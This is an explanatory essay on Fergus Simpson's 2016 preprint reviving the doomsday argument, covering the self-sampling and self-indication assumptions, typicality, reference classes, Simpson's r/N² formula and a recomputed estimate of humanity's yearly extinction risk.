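# Fergus Simpson's "Apocalypse Now? Reviving the Doomsday Argument"

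## The doomsday argument and the objection Simpson set out to answer

"Apocalypse Now? Reviving the Doomsday Argument" is a 14-page paper that the cosmologist Fergus Simpson posted on the preprint server arXiv in November 2016. It defends the doomsday argument, which uses probabilistic reasoning about the number of people who have lived so far to conclude that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise expect. Simpson's version yields an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year. The paper's new claim is that this version holds even under the self-indication assumption, a principle about reasoning from one's own existence that, if correct, exactly cancels the usual doomsday argument.

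Simpson worked at the University of Barcelona's Institute of Cosmos Sciences and had already applied similar statistics to extraterrestrial life. Simpson estimated in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* that most planets with life are smaller than the Earth. Live Science's *Aliens Will Be Bear-Size, According to Math* reported a related estimate that most intelligent aliens would weigh nearly 700 pounds. The doomsday paper appears never to have been published in a journal.

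### The Carter–Leslie argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first. Bostrom and Ćirković point out in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that Carter did not publish on it, though later writers often cite a 1983 paper of his as its source. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989 and went on to write more about it than anyone else.

The physicist Ken Olum states the argument clearly, though he rejects it. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) supposes that about 60 billion people have been born so far. A person alive today then has a birth rank, r, or position in the order of all human births, of roughly 60 billion. The example allows only two possible futures. In the short one, S, humanity dies out fairly soon and the total number of people who ever live, N, is 200 billion. In the long one,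 L, N is 200 trillion.

Before thinking about birth rank, we have some opinion about which future is likelier, based on what we know of wars, asteroids and the like. These are the prior probabilities, P(S) and P(L). Bayes' rule gives the posterior probabilities, the ones we should hold once we take the birth rank into account:

P(S | r) / P(L | r) = [P(r | S) / P(r | L)] × [P(S) / P(L)]

The doomsday argument sets the value of the first bracket. If we are equally likely to occupy any position in the human sequence, the chance of having one particular rank is 1/N. That is one in 200 billion under S and one in 200 trillion under L, so the bracket equals 1000. Someone who began with even odds ends with odds of 1000 to 1 in favor of the short future, or a probability of 1000/1001, which *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* also derives. Nick Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*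 starts with only a 5% chance of the short future, and the same step raises it to about 98%. Someone would end up undecided only if they started by giving the short future a chance of about one in a thousand.

Any rank r up to 200 billion gives the same factor of 1000, so it makes no difference here that Bostrom and Ćirković use 70 billion and Simpson uses 100 billion. The estimate of r matters only when someone uses the argument to predict a date for doomsday.

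Leslie insisted that the argument proves only a shift in probability. Someone with overwhelming evidence that humanity will last could accept every step and still be fairly confident, though less than before. Bostrom illustrates the shift with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You pick an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball, and find that it has the number 7. The urn is now almost certainly the small one (99.999%), because the chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. Nobody disputes the arithmetic for urns, but people disagree about whether a person's place in history is like a ball drawn from an urn that was chosen independently of how many balls it holds.

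### Gott's version

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a simpler argument, which he had found independently, that uses elapsed time instead of birth rank. If there is nothing special about the moment at which we observe something, we should expect that moment to fall at random within the thing's lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that it falls after the first 2.5% of that lifetime and before the last 2.5%. At the first of these limits, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at the second it is 1/39 as long. In a popular account of the method, Gott applied it to our species, which has existed for around 200,000 years, and concluded with 95% confidence that humans will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

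The answer depends heavily on whether we count years or births. If we count births, as Bostrom does with a past of 60 billion, the same rule leaves between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people still to come. Olum reports a similar calculation in which Gott starts from 70 billion births and finds that the current birth rate is unlikely to continue for more than 19,000 years. The two measures give such different answers because few people were alive for most of the species' 200,000 years, and the population has since grown enormously. Simpson counts births, which is the more pessimistic choice.

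Gott's first paper used no prior probabilities, and critics immediately objected. In Bostrom's example, someone who knew of a plot to blow up Stonehenge would not estimate its future from its age. Gott then supplied a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime. This prior is scale-invariant, meaning that it gives every factor of ten the same probability. Multiplying it by the 1/T chance of observing any particular moment gives a posterior proportional to 1/T², which reproduces Gott's ranges. Simpson's calculation uses a prior of the same family.

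Olum thinks this prior is unreasonable for any ordinary object. It needs an upper limit, or the probabilities do not add up to one, and Gott suggested 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years. With that limit, the chance that a newly built wall will last between one and 100,000 years is one in a million.

Gott's predictions had nevertheless done quite well, and Olum investigated why using the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Gott's method ignores the fact that long-running shows are more likely to be on when somebody looks, and its prior gives far too much weight to extremely long runs. These two mistakes roughly cancel for established shows, but not for very young ones. Gott's rule gave one young show a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, while the chance based on the records was 78%. The standard objection to the Carter–Leslie argument applies the correction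 for the first mistake to people instead of shows.

### Two assumptions about being someone

Bostrom proposed the self-sampling assumption (SSA) as a principle to support assigning a chance of 1/N to each birth rank. Under SSA, each of us should reason as if we had been drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in our reference class. An observer is a being that can reason about its own place in the universe, and the reference class is the population from which we imagine being drawn. Bostrom and Ćirković describe SSA as a rule for setting certain conditional probabilities, so it does not require an actual random draw.

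Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one reasons as if drawn at random from all possible observers, not just actual ones. A hypothesis on which more people exist gives one more chances to exist, so one's existence is evidence for it, in proportion to the number of people. Bostrom and Olum both present SIA as an addition to SSA, in which one first multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its number of observers, then treats oneself as a random one of them.

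Olum uses a thought experiment from Leslie and Bostrom to show how the two differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA alone, you consider heads and tails equally likely before you see your room number. Since only one in a hundred people would be in those rooms if the coin landed tails, and everyone would be if it landed heads, you should now be 99% sure of heads. With SIA, you start out 99% sure of tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and seeing your room number brings you to even odds.

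The right answer depends on what kind of selection existence resembles, and Olum compares two laboratory versions. In the first, an experimenter tosses the coin and then fills the rooms from a large pool of volunteers. Being picked at all is then evidence of tails, and everyone agrees that the final odds are even. In the second, the experimenter has promised you a place however the coin lands, and everyone agrees that the final probability of heads is 99%. Olum argues that real life is like the first version, because the second gives one person a guarantee that most of the thousand could not have had. Leslie had already objected that this kind of reasoning treats us as if we had once been immaterial souls hoping for a body, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there were to be.

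### The cancellation

Applied to the human future, SIA removes the doomsday shift in two lines. Write P(N) for the prior probability that the total is N. The first line takes account of one's existence and the second of one's birth rank:

P(N | I exist) ∝ N × P(N)

P(N | r) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N), for every N at least as large as r

In Olum's example, the odds of a long future start even. Taking our existence into account raises them to 1000 to 1, and taking our birth rank into account then returns them to even. The only remaining restriction is that the total number of people cannot be smaller than the number already born.

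Dennis Dieks made this move in 1992, though "not very transparently" according to Bostrom and Ćirković. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), Kopf, Krtouš and Page were the first to show that the cancellation is exact. They compare the two futures to two roads, one with many more houses than the other. A house picked at random from both roads together is probably on the longer road. If we then learn that it is, say, the seventh from the north end, it is equally likely to be on either road, because each road has exactly one seventh house.

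Kopf and colleagues concluded that the doomsday argument depends on what the prior describes, not that the argument is wrong. P(N) needs no doomsday correction if it is the probability of a human history with N people in it, estimated by studying the causes of extinction, but it does if it is the probability that *I* live in such a history. They thought the first quantity was the more natural starting point, and it seems to be the one that an estimate of the risk of nuclear war would provide.

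Some authors reach the same conclusion without any principle about possible people. Dieks (2007) argues that our ordinary forecasts already take our date into account, because we make them knowing that we live now, before the events in question. Forgetting the date would change those forecasts drastically, and learning it again would only restore them. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats a known birth rank as part of the description of the person who has it, so the rank only rules out totals smaller than itself. An answer to SIA alone would not address either argument.

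SIA remains controversial, mainly because of what it implies when there is no birth rank to cancel it. Bostrom imagines physicists about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as nearly a refutation of SIA. Olum accepts that the philosopher may be right, but suggests that theories might deserve less credence the larger the universe they propose.

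Rejecting SIA also causes problems. Matthew Adelstein's *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) describes a bomb that will destroy an otherwise secure and populous world only if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47. Without SIA, people living early in that world should expect the number to be 47, merely because so many people would live after them if it were not.

### Simpson's complaint

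Simpson's abstract calls the principle the "Self-Indexing Assumption", presumably by mistake, since the body of the paper uses the usual name. The objection to the principle is that if all people in all generations reasoned this way, most of them would conclude that they lived unusually early in history, which cannot be true of most people.

For example, if the prior gives the longer of Olum's two futures a 95% chance, SIA leaves that figure unchanged, so anyone with a birth rank below 200 billion should be 95% sure of belonging to the first thousandth of humanity. If history then stops at 200 billion people, everyone who ever lived was entitled to that belief, and it was false for all of them.

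This is uncomfortable, but it is not a contradiction. Suppose there are many separate histories, 95% of them long and 5% short, as in the prior. Each contains one person of rank 60 billion, and 95% of those people live in long histories, so their confidence is exactly right. Believers in the doomsday argument at the same rank would be 98% sure that their history was short, and 95% of them would be wrong. Leslie replied that such examples address a different question, because the doomsday argument concerns a single history that nobody can repeat. Simpson similarly counts errors among the people of one actual history, so his complaint will persuade only those who already think that a person should reason as a typical member of that group.

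## Whether we may treat ourselves as typical observers

Simpson's calculation relies on typicality, the assumption that someone who lacks other information should reason as if drawn at random from a population. Hartle and Srednicki (2007) wrote in *Are We Typical?* that there are "no observational data supporting an assumption that we are typical" in any class of observers. Simpson replies that anyone can collect such data in a few minutes, then extends the argument in four steps to observers on other planets.

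### From blood types to other planets

The first step is to list your traits, such as hair color, blood type and country of birth, and compare them with the world's population. You will probably find that you mostly belong to the larger categories. Simpson thinks that unless we may treat ourselves as typical observers, we cannot justify the ordinary belief that we are more likely to have a common blood type than a rare one.

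Next, imagine that you have amnesia and have forgotten where you were born. To estimate the odds of each country, you should weight it by the number of people born there. Any other weighting would favor some nationalities over others, and the odds would change whenever a country split up or merged with a neighbor. Now suppose that people have settled other planets. Their colonies are in effect distant countries, so you should weight them by population too. Finally, suppose instead that the inhabitants of those planets evolved there independently. The observers are in the same places and in the same numbers, so Simpson sees no reason to change the odds. He concludes that we should consider ourselves typical of a class that includes any observers elsewhere.

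Simpson can answer Hartle and Srednicki with personal data if the reference class is humanity. But they were concerned with classes that mix humans with other kinds of observers, and nobody has data on those. Simpson's fourth step extends the argument to such classes only by analogy.

The analogy is also incomplete, because the person with amnesia assumes that all the countries or planets exist and asks only which is home, while the doomsday argument concerns which of several possible histories is real. The astronomer Brian Lacki separates these two questions with a thought experiment in which experimenters wake someone on one day or on two, erasing her memory of each waking. If she knows that both a one-day run and a two-day run will take place, one of the three wakings belongs to the short run, so the chance that she is in it is 1/3. If the experimenters will hold only one run and she has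 no idea which, Lacki (2021) argues in *The Noonday Argument* that she should start with a probability of 1/2 for each, because the number of wakings is no evidence of which run they chose. One could accept Simpson's four steps for the first kind of question and reject them for the second. Simpson makes the two questions more alike by supposing that many civilizations exist, but nobody knows how large they are.

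### Whether anything drew us

In Hartle and Srednicki's main example, one theory predicts that intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere far outnumber humans, and a rival theory predicts that there are none. Someone who reasons as a typical observer multiplies the first theory's probability by the fraction of intelligent beings who would be human if it were true. This nearly rules out the first theory before anyone has looked for the beings on Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy because it assumes, without evidence, that some process picked us at random. They allow a preference for theories that make us typical, provided that people state it openly as part of their prior.

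Garriga and Vilenkin answered that we can treat ourselves as typical even if no physical process picked us at random. Reasoning as a random member of a class "simply improves the odds" of a correct prediction, they wrote in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007). This is a good reason for people who know that the class exists but don't know their place in it, though it is weaker when the size of the class is in dispute.

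The statistician Andrew Gelman made the no-draw objection to Simpson in April 2016, seven months before the doomsday paper appeared. He was discussing Simpson's work on inhabited planets. *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (2015) had argued that observers should expect their planet to be larger than a randomly chosen inhabited planet, because larger planets probably hold more observers. Gelman replied that we are not randomly selected creatures ("we're just us"), and asked why anyone should sample creatures instead of molecules, cells, families or societies.

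Simpson answered with the cases of colonized planets and independently evolved ones, which became his third and fourth steps. He added that his stream of consciousness is housed in a "shell", his body. Since he has no idea how he ended up in this one, he considers every shell that houses a conscious mind equally probable. Gelman still saw no justification for the model and wrote that "there ain't no urn", though he conceded that a refutation would need a worked case in which Simpson's method gave wrong answers. The shell answer is also awkward for a defender of the doomsday argument because it resembles the picture of souls waiting for bodies that Leslie used as an objection to SIA.

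Lacki gives an example of an actual draw. Suppose a history contains either one person or two, with even odds, and an alien visits at an unknown time and meets the first person. The alien should put the chance of the one-person history at 2/3, because in the two-person history it could have met the second person instead. On Lacki's account, the doomsday argument works for the alien but not for the first person, who should stay at 1/2 because a first person exists in both histories.

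Lacki does not cite Simpson, but his other objection applies to anyone who uses typicality without restriction. His example gives solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being, a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. A randomly chosen observer is certain to be you if solipsism is true, but has at most a one in 100 billion chance of being you if other people are real. Combining these probabilities gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of solipsism. Lacki avoids this result by dividing solipsism into all the different lives that a lone observer might imagine, so that a life exactly like yours gets only a tiny fraction of the original one-in-a-billion chance. His example therefore shows that one must be careful in setting up the hypotheses, and it leaves room for a more careful use of typicality.

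### The median country and the median person's country

Simpson argues that claiming complete ignorance does not avoid the dispute, because nobody can be neutral about both themselves and their group. His example ranks 233 countries by population. The median country is Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, but the median person lives in Pakistan, with 192 million, because as many people live in larger countries as in smaller ones. If you are neutral about your country, you give it a 50% chance of being larger than Slovakia, whereas if you are neutral about yourself, you give it a 50% chance of being larger than Pakistan. Holding both beliefs leaves zero probability for the countries in between, where over 48% of the world's people live.

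The two beliefs do contradict each other, but giving up either one removes the contradiction. A commenter on Gelman's blog kept the first, arguing that everyone on a planet is right or wrong together, so the chance that I live on a populous planet is the chance that my planet is populous, or 50%. The same reasoning gives about a 2% chance of living in a country more populous than Pakistan, which is odd but consistent. To prefer the second belief, Simpson has to rely on the amnesia step.

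Simpson uses the gap between the two medians to address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have heard from no other civilization if intelligent life is common. He builds three toy models in which the median observer belongs to a living population of 7 billion. Only about one civilization in a thousand is larger than that in one model, and one in a million in another. In all three, the median civilization has fewer than a million members, which he thinks is too few for an extensive space program. He adds that we could easily overlook harmless alien probes, and that probes that consumed a planet's resources would have prevented observers from evolving there. The small populations follow from assuming that we are typical observers and that civilizations vary enormously in size, so the silence is not independent evidence for either assumption.

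Two philosophers have accepted this way of reasoning and still rejected the numbers Simpson drew from it. Ruhmkorff and Jiang (2019), in *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials*, reply to his work on inhabited planets, not to the doomsday paper. They agree that our civilization is probably more populous than most, our planet larger and our bodies smaller. But they dispute his figure of 314 kilograms for a typical alien on several grounds:

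- Simpson relies on a biological relation between body mass and population density that fits humans before large-scale farming, and combines it with our modern population. Applied to modern humans, the relation would give us a mass of about 0.17 kilograms.
- The figure depends on how widely he lets body mass vary, and he chose the upper limit with little evidence.
- Larger planets may offer more species to domesticate, so farming could explain some of the population difference that he attributes to size.
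- His definition of a civilization tends to leave out those that span several planets or species, which biases the result toward small populations.

The dispute is about what one has to add to the assumption of typicality to get a number, not about the assumption itself. *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) raises a related doubt about Simpson's 2017 work on ocean planets, which counts only observers who live on land. Simpson argued there that land and ocean observers are very unlikely to exist in similar numbers, so our living on land suggests that land dwellers far outnumber ocean dwellers.

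### Typical of what?

Anyone who accepts typicality still has to choose a reference class. Simpson considers the choice harmless. To explain why, he ranks people by latitude of birth instead of date of birth, counting from the South Pole. The analogy assumes that we know nothing about what lies north of our birthplace, to match our ignorance of the future. Simpson was born at about 56°N, and he can compare himself with all humans, Europeans, Britons, Scots, or people born in the same hospital. Within each class, he says, the number born farther south is a reasonable estimate of the number born farther north. The totals differ between classes because each is an estimate of the size of a different group.

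Simpson also warns against choosing a reference class by a landmark that we have only just passed. Few people live between Barcelona, where he worked, and the Mediterranean to its south, but that does not mean that few people live to the north. Likewise, relatively few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, which Simpson says is no reason to forecast an imminent apocalypse. We can always find a landmark in the recent past, but we cannot see the ones that lie just ahead of us, such as the arrival of strong AI.

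The rule removes a real bias, but it leaves open which class has to end for the result to count as doom. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, imagines descendants who implant computers in their brains before colonizing the galaxy. If the implants disqualify them from the class, the class could end while they flourish. Simpson avoids this by counting every future observer on Earth, whether or not they are *Homo sapiens*. The end of that class is much closer to what people mean by extinction, but he has to assume that we are typical of a group that may include beings very unlike us.

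Olum shows that this assumption can greatly change the answer. He modifies the coin-toss example so that tails adds 990 chimpanzees to the ten humans, instead of 990 more people. You find that you are one of the humans. Under SSA, you should be 99% sure of heads if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, but only 50% sure if they do not. You would therefore have to decide whether chimpanzees are sophisticated enough to count, even though you already know you are not one. Under SIA, you end at even odds either way, which Olum considers a point in its favor.

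Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, who do not cite Simpson, also conclude that the choice is harmless, provided that the class is at least as large as the question requires. A birth rank alone produces no doomsday shift in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, but they also imagine selecting one person at random, and the resulting factor of 1/N restores the shift. To see what happens when the class grows, let N_S be the total number of *Homo sapiens* who ever live, N_H the total for the genus *Homo*, and f the fraction N_S/N_H. The chance of selecting you is:

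from *Homo sapiens*: 1/N_S

from *Homo*: 1/N_H = f × (1/N_S)

In the second line, a random member of *Homo* belongs to our species with probability f and, given that, is you with probability 1/N_S. If our beliefs about f do not depend on N_S, the extra factor does not change the forecast for *Homo sapiens*. A forecast for *Homo* as a whole uses a birth rank that also counts members of the earlier species. That rank is larger, so the forecast is more optimistic.

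The condition about f matters. Suppose the class includes all animals, and we already know that 200 quadrillion of them are not human. The total is then only about 0.1% larger with 200 trillion humans than with 200 billion, and the doomsday shift almost vanishes. Brewer and colleagues correct for this sort of dependence in an appendix. Enlarging the class is safe only if one's prior beliefs are about proportions, and not about the number of outsiders.

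### People at the extremes

Critics have also imagined the doomsday argument being made by people who would get the wrong answer, such as someone living near the North Pole or someone who lived hundreds of years ago. Simpson's birthplace almost makes him such a person. Only a small fraction of humanity is born north of 56°N, so an estimate based on his birthplace would be far too high for the whole world, though reasonable for Scots.

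Simpson replies that a method that is right 98% of the time must fail 2% of the time, and that it fails for the people at the extremes. Someone who ranked the population in 50 independent ways would probably be extreme in one of them, and the method would succeed in the other 49. Brewer and colleagues make the same point with Monaco, the birthplace of about four people in a million. Someone born there who knew nothing about countries' populations could be 75% sure that Monaco had more people than the United States. Brewer and colleagues note that ordinary statistics also allows for misleading data, but that here the misled people really exist.

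This is a good answer to the objection that the method sometimes fails. The millionth human would have predicted far too short a future, but only one in 100,000 of the people born so far came that early. However, like Simpson's complaint about SIA, the answer relies on counting how many people in a single history would be wrong, so it already assumes that we are typical.

### Position in time

Simpson ends his paper with questions for skeptics. In the second, he asks why our position among humans should be representative in space but not in time. Mike Lampton, a space scientist at Berkeley, answered in *Doomsday: A Response to Simpson's Second Question* (2020). He agrees that we can calculate typical locations when we have the complete distribution of people in space. For the distribution in time, we have records of the past but no knowledge of the future, and he thinks this asymmetry invalidates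 the comparison.

In Simpson's latitude example, everyone to the north is hidden from us, yet most people would still make a fair guess, so ignorance of one side cannot be the whole difference between that example and the doomsday argument. A better difference is that the northerners already exist, while the number of future people may not yet be settled. Simpson's example does not address this. Olum reports that Leslie himself thought the doomsday argument depended on the absence of "radical indeterminism".

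Lampton had raised two other objections a year earlier. People needed writing, mathematics and probability theory to discover the doomsday argument, so they would discover it at a birth rank of around 100 billion whatever happened afterward. Our rank would then be no more surprising in a long history than in a short one. This somewhat weakens the case for treating the present discussion as a random moment. But people in a long history could keep considering the argument long after its discovery, unless, as Lampton suggests, they soon outgrow it.

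His mathematical objection, in *Doomsday: Two Flaws* (2019), is that our birth rank cannot favor early doom over late doom. He compares a total of between 10¹¹ and 10¹² people with one of between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, and treats every individual total as equally likely beforehand. If N people ever live, the chance of having our birth rank is 1/N. Adding up these chances gives 2.303 for each range, so the two ranges come out equally likely.

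But the later range contains a million times as many possible totals. If each total is equally likely, late doom starts out a million times more probable than early doom, and taking our birth rank into account brings the odds down to even, which is the full doomsday shift. Lampton also tries a prior proportional to 1/N, which gives the two ranges even starting odds, and finds early doom a million times more likely. He dismisses this as "exactly what we put in with the priors", but the prior gave even odds, and the factor of a million came from the birth rank.

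## From birth rank to a yearly risk of extinction

A birth rank shifts the odds between short and long futures, but estimating a date for extinction also requires prior odds for every possible total number of human births and a rate of future births. Simpson gets his prior odds from a model of many civilizations. He works through the model with balls and urns before applying it to people, because he thinks the subject of our own extinction invites bias. He compares this to how experimenters hide their results from themselves until the analysis is finished.

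### Balls in urns of unknown size

Suppose several urns represent planets on which observers originated, and the balls in them represent the observers. The urns may hold different numbers of balls, and the balls in each urn are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Someone pours all the balls together, draws one and reads its number, r. We want to know N, the number of balls in the urn that the drawn ball came from.

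In Simpson's first example, there are 20 balls in ten urns, and the drawn ball has the number 3. Suppose that only three arrangements are possible:

- Ten urns hold 2 balls each. No ball has the number 3, so the draw rules this arrangement out.
- Five urns hold 3 balls each and five hold 1. Five of the 20 balls have the number 3.
- One urn holds 11 balls and nine hold 1. Only one of the 20 balls has the number 3.

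If the arrangements were equally likely before the draw, the second is now five times as likely as the third.

The average urn holds 2 balls in all three arrangements, so this example can't show what happens when the average changes. To show that, Simpson imagines drawing a ball numbered 20 from a million balls divided equally among an unknown number of urns. If each urn holds 20 balls, one ball in 20 has that number. If each holds 1,000, only one in 1,000 does, and if a single urn holds all the balls, one in a million does. Drawing a 20 is therefore evidence for small urns, as long as they hold at least 20 balls.

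The general rule combines these two effects. Let G be a full description of how urn sizes vary, p(N | G) the fraction of urns that hold N balls, and μ the mean number of balls per urn. Larger urns contribute more balls, so the chance that the drawn ball came from an urn of size N is N × p(N | G)/μ. The chance that a ball from such an urn has the number r is 1/N, or zero if N is smaller than r. When we multiply these, the two factors of N cancel:

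p(N and r | G) = p(N | G)/μ, for N ≥ r

We don't know G, so we add up the results for all the candidates, giving each its prior probability π(G):

p(N | r) ∝ Σ π(G) × p(N | G)/μ(G), for N ≥ r

If we knew G, the distribution of civilization sizes, our birth rank would only rule out sizes below r. Simpson's additional shift toward doom comes entirely from our ignorance of G, because dividing by μ favors candidates for G in which civilizations are small on average.

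### Where r/N² comes from

Simpson's candidates are Pareto distributions, a family of power laws that researchers have used to describe the populations of cities, among other things. Each has a minimum size, N_m, and an index, α, which is greater than 1 and controls how quickly larger sizes become rare:

p(N | α, N_m) = α N_m^α / N^(α+1), for N ≥ N_m

The mean is μ = α N_m/(α − 1). Simpson gives the minimum size a scale-invariant prior, proportional to 1/N_m. For any given α, the general rule then requires an integral over all minimum sizes up to N:

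∫ [(α − 1)/(α N_m)] × [α N_m^α / N^(α+1)] × [1/N_m] dN_m = 1/N²

The index has dropped out. Scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one gives Simpson's central formula:

p(N | r) = r/N², for N ≥ r

Simpson finds it remarkable that any prior on α leads to the same answer, and he takes this as a sign that the result applies broadly. It is even more general than he says, but the reason is the prior on N_m. Take a distribution of any shape f with a finite mean m, and stretch it by an unknown factor s. Then p(N | s) = f(N/s)/s, and the mean size is ms. Give s the prior 1/s, and write x for N/s:

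∫ [1/(ms)] × [f(N/s)/s] × [1/s] ds = [1/(mN²)] × ∫ x f(x) dx = 1/N²

The last integral is m by definition, so the shape always cancels. Even a model where all civilizations are the same size gives 1/N². Gott had derived the equivalent formula for lifetimes without assuming any other civilizations.

A different prior on the scale does change the answer. If the prior is proportional to 1/s^q, the chance of more than B further births becomes [r/(B + r)]^q, provided the distribution's tail is not too heavy. Simpson uses q = 1, which gives a 10.5% risk of extinction by 2100 with his figures for births. The risk would be about 5% with q = 1/2 and about 20% with q = 2.

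The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's rule, which uses a prior without a scale, suits only things for which we can identify no typical lifetime. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs, all more than ten years old, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of 2:1 in Gott's favor. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by the time Caves checked in 2008.

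Assuming ignorance of the scale is more reasonable in Simpson's case than for dogs, because we know roughly how long dogs live, but nobody has seen the whole history of another civilization. Still, evidence about asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons bears on how long a species like ours might last, and Simpson's prior leaves it all out.

Caves also objects to deriving Gott's rule from a prior of 1/T. He multiplies the prior by T, the same correction for long-lasting things that Olum made for Broadway shows. After that correction, only a prior of 1/T² produces Gott's rule. A corrected 1/T prior gives probabilities that do not add up to a finite total, so it cannot produce a forecast.

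Simpson offers a check that needs no prior. Suppose everyone in a group uses their birth rank r to guess the group's final size as 2r − 1. In a group of ten, the guesses are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and they average 10. The average guess equals the true size for any group, so 2r − 1 is an unbiased estimator. It is also the median of Simpson's formula, after a small correction for treating whole numbers as continuous.

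He presents this agreement as support for both methods, but it depends on his choice of prior. With q = 2, the median would be only about 1.4r. An estimator can also be right on average while most individual guesses are poor, as in the group of ten. The formula gives no finite mean, because extremely large totals contribute too much to it, so 2r − 1 is the best guess only for someone who wants the median.

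### The forecast

If B people are still to be born, then N = B + r. Adding up the probabilities in Simpson's formula gives:

P(at most B further births) = B/(B + r)

Simpson takes r to be 100 billion, an estimate motivated by the demographer Carl Haub's article *How many people have ever lived on earth?* (1995). Because r is uncertain, he lets it vary from a third of this value to three times it, with a uniform prior on its logarithm. He assumes 140 million births a year, close to the rate over the preceding thirty years.

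More recent figures are available for both inputs. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of people born by 2022 at 117 billion, and births since then bring the total to about 117.5 billion. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which Our World in Data updates with United Nations data, gives 132 million births for 2025. The table compares Simpson's published results with the formula's results for both sets of inputs.

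| | Simpson's published figure | 2016 inputs | 2016 inputs, averaged over r | 2026 inputs | 2026 inputs, averaged over r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first year | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Risk by the end of 2100 | 13% | 10.5% | 12% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Median time remaining | about 700 years | 714 years | 714 years | 890 years | 890 years |

Simpson's 0.2% is therefore 0.17% rounded up. A constant risk of 0.2% a year from 2016 would add up to 15.5% by 2100, which is more than his own 13%. He concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe "currently exceeds 0.2%", but the formula does not support that. The formula also does not cover catastrophes that leave survivors to have children, since it concerns only the total number of births.

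The risk also falls over time, because each additional birth raises r. If the number of births per year stays constant, the risk halves by the median extinction date. This is why Simpson's risk of 0.2% a year for this century is consistent with his median of 700 years. If the risk stayed at 0.2%, the median would be less than 350 years. With his central inputs, there is a 95% chance that humanity has between 18 and about 28,000 years left.

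The risk of extinction by 2100 is lower with the 2026 inputs partly because ten of the original 84 years have already passed. Over a full 84 years, the 2026 inputs would give a risk of 8.6%, compared with 10.5% for Simpson's inputs.

The number of past births remains very uncertain. The Population Reference Bureau has no demographic data for more than 99% of human existence, and 46 billion of its 117 billion births fall between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, when population figures are largely guesswork. The blog post *How many people have ever lived?* (Random Lives, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the Bureau's method and cites estimates of the population in 10,000 BCE from 1 million to 20 million. The start date matters much less. Haub began in 50,000 BCE and the Bureau now begins in 190,000 BCE, but the extra 140,000 years add fewer than 8 billion births. Simpson's threefold allowance seems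 sensible, and it raises the risk of extinction by 2100 by only about 1.5 percentage points.

### Births as a clock

Counting births rather than years accounts for past population growth. More than half of all births have occurred since 1 CE, in about 1% of our species' history, so it is unsurprising for a randomly chosen person to live in a crowded, recent century. Someone who counted years would have to treat living in such a century as a coincidence.

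Counting births instead of years makes the forecast much shorter. One hundred billion births over 200,000 years is an average of 500,000 a year, and the current rate of 140 million a year is 280 times that. At the current rate, as many people as have ever lived would be born in the next 714 years, whereas Gott's count of years gives a median future of 200,000 years.

Simpson's formula also ties the annual risk to the birth rate, so doubling the number of births in a year would double that year's risk, even if nothing had become more dangerous. This is reasonable for someone whose prior beliefs are about how many people will ever live. It is harder to accept for a danger such as an asteroid impact, which we would expect to depend on how much time passes, not on how many people are born.

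Simpson's assumption that the number of births per year stays constant is a separate problem. According to the Population Reference Bureau's figures, about 9 billion people had been born by 8000 BCE, and there were some 400,000 births a year, so the same method would have given a median of about 22,500 more years. The next 46 billion births took only 8,000 years. The forecast of births would have been reasonable, since the total is now 13 times what it was then, but the conversion into years would have been far off.

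The assumption looks safe for the next few decades. Ritchie and Mathieu report projections of around 135 million births a year for two decades, followed by a slow decline. Some forecasts show a faster decline. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the world's population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

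Fewer births a year would lengthen the forecast time to extinction, but only if births don't dwindle to nothing. If they fell by 1% every year, only about 13 billion more people would be born. Simpson's formula gives roughly a 10% chance that so few will be born, and in that case the falling birth rate could itself cause humanity's extinction.

### Longer lives and other planets

Simpson's optimistic reading is that his result limits the number of people, not the number of years, so humanity could last far longer if technology extended lives almost indefinitely and births became rare. He adds that this would not help if the right reference class consists of observer-moments, which are short segments of experience, instead of whole lives. One person who lived for 10,000 years would then count as much as many people with ordinary lifespans.

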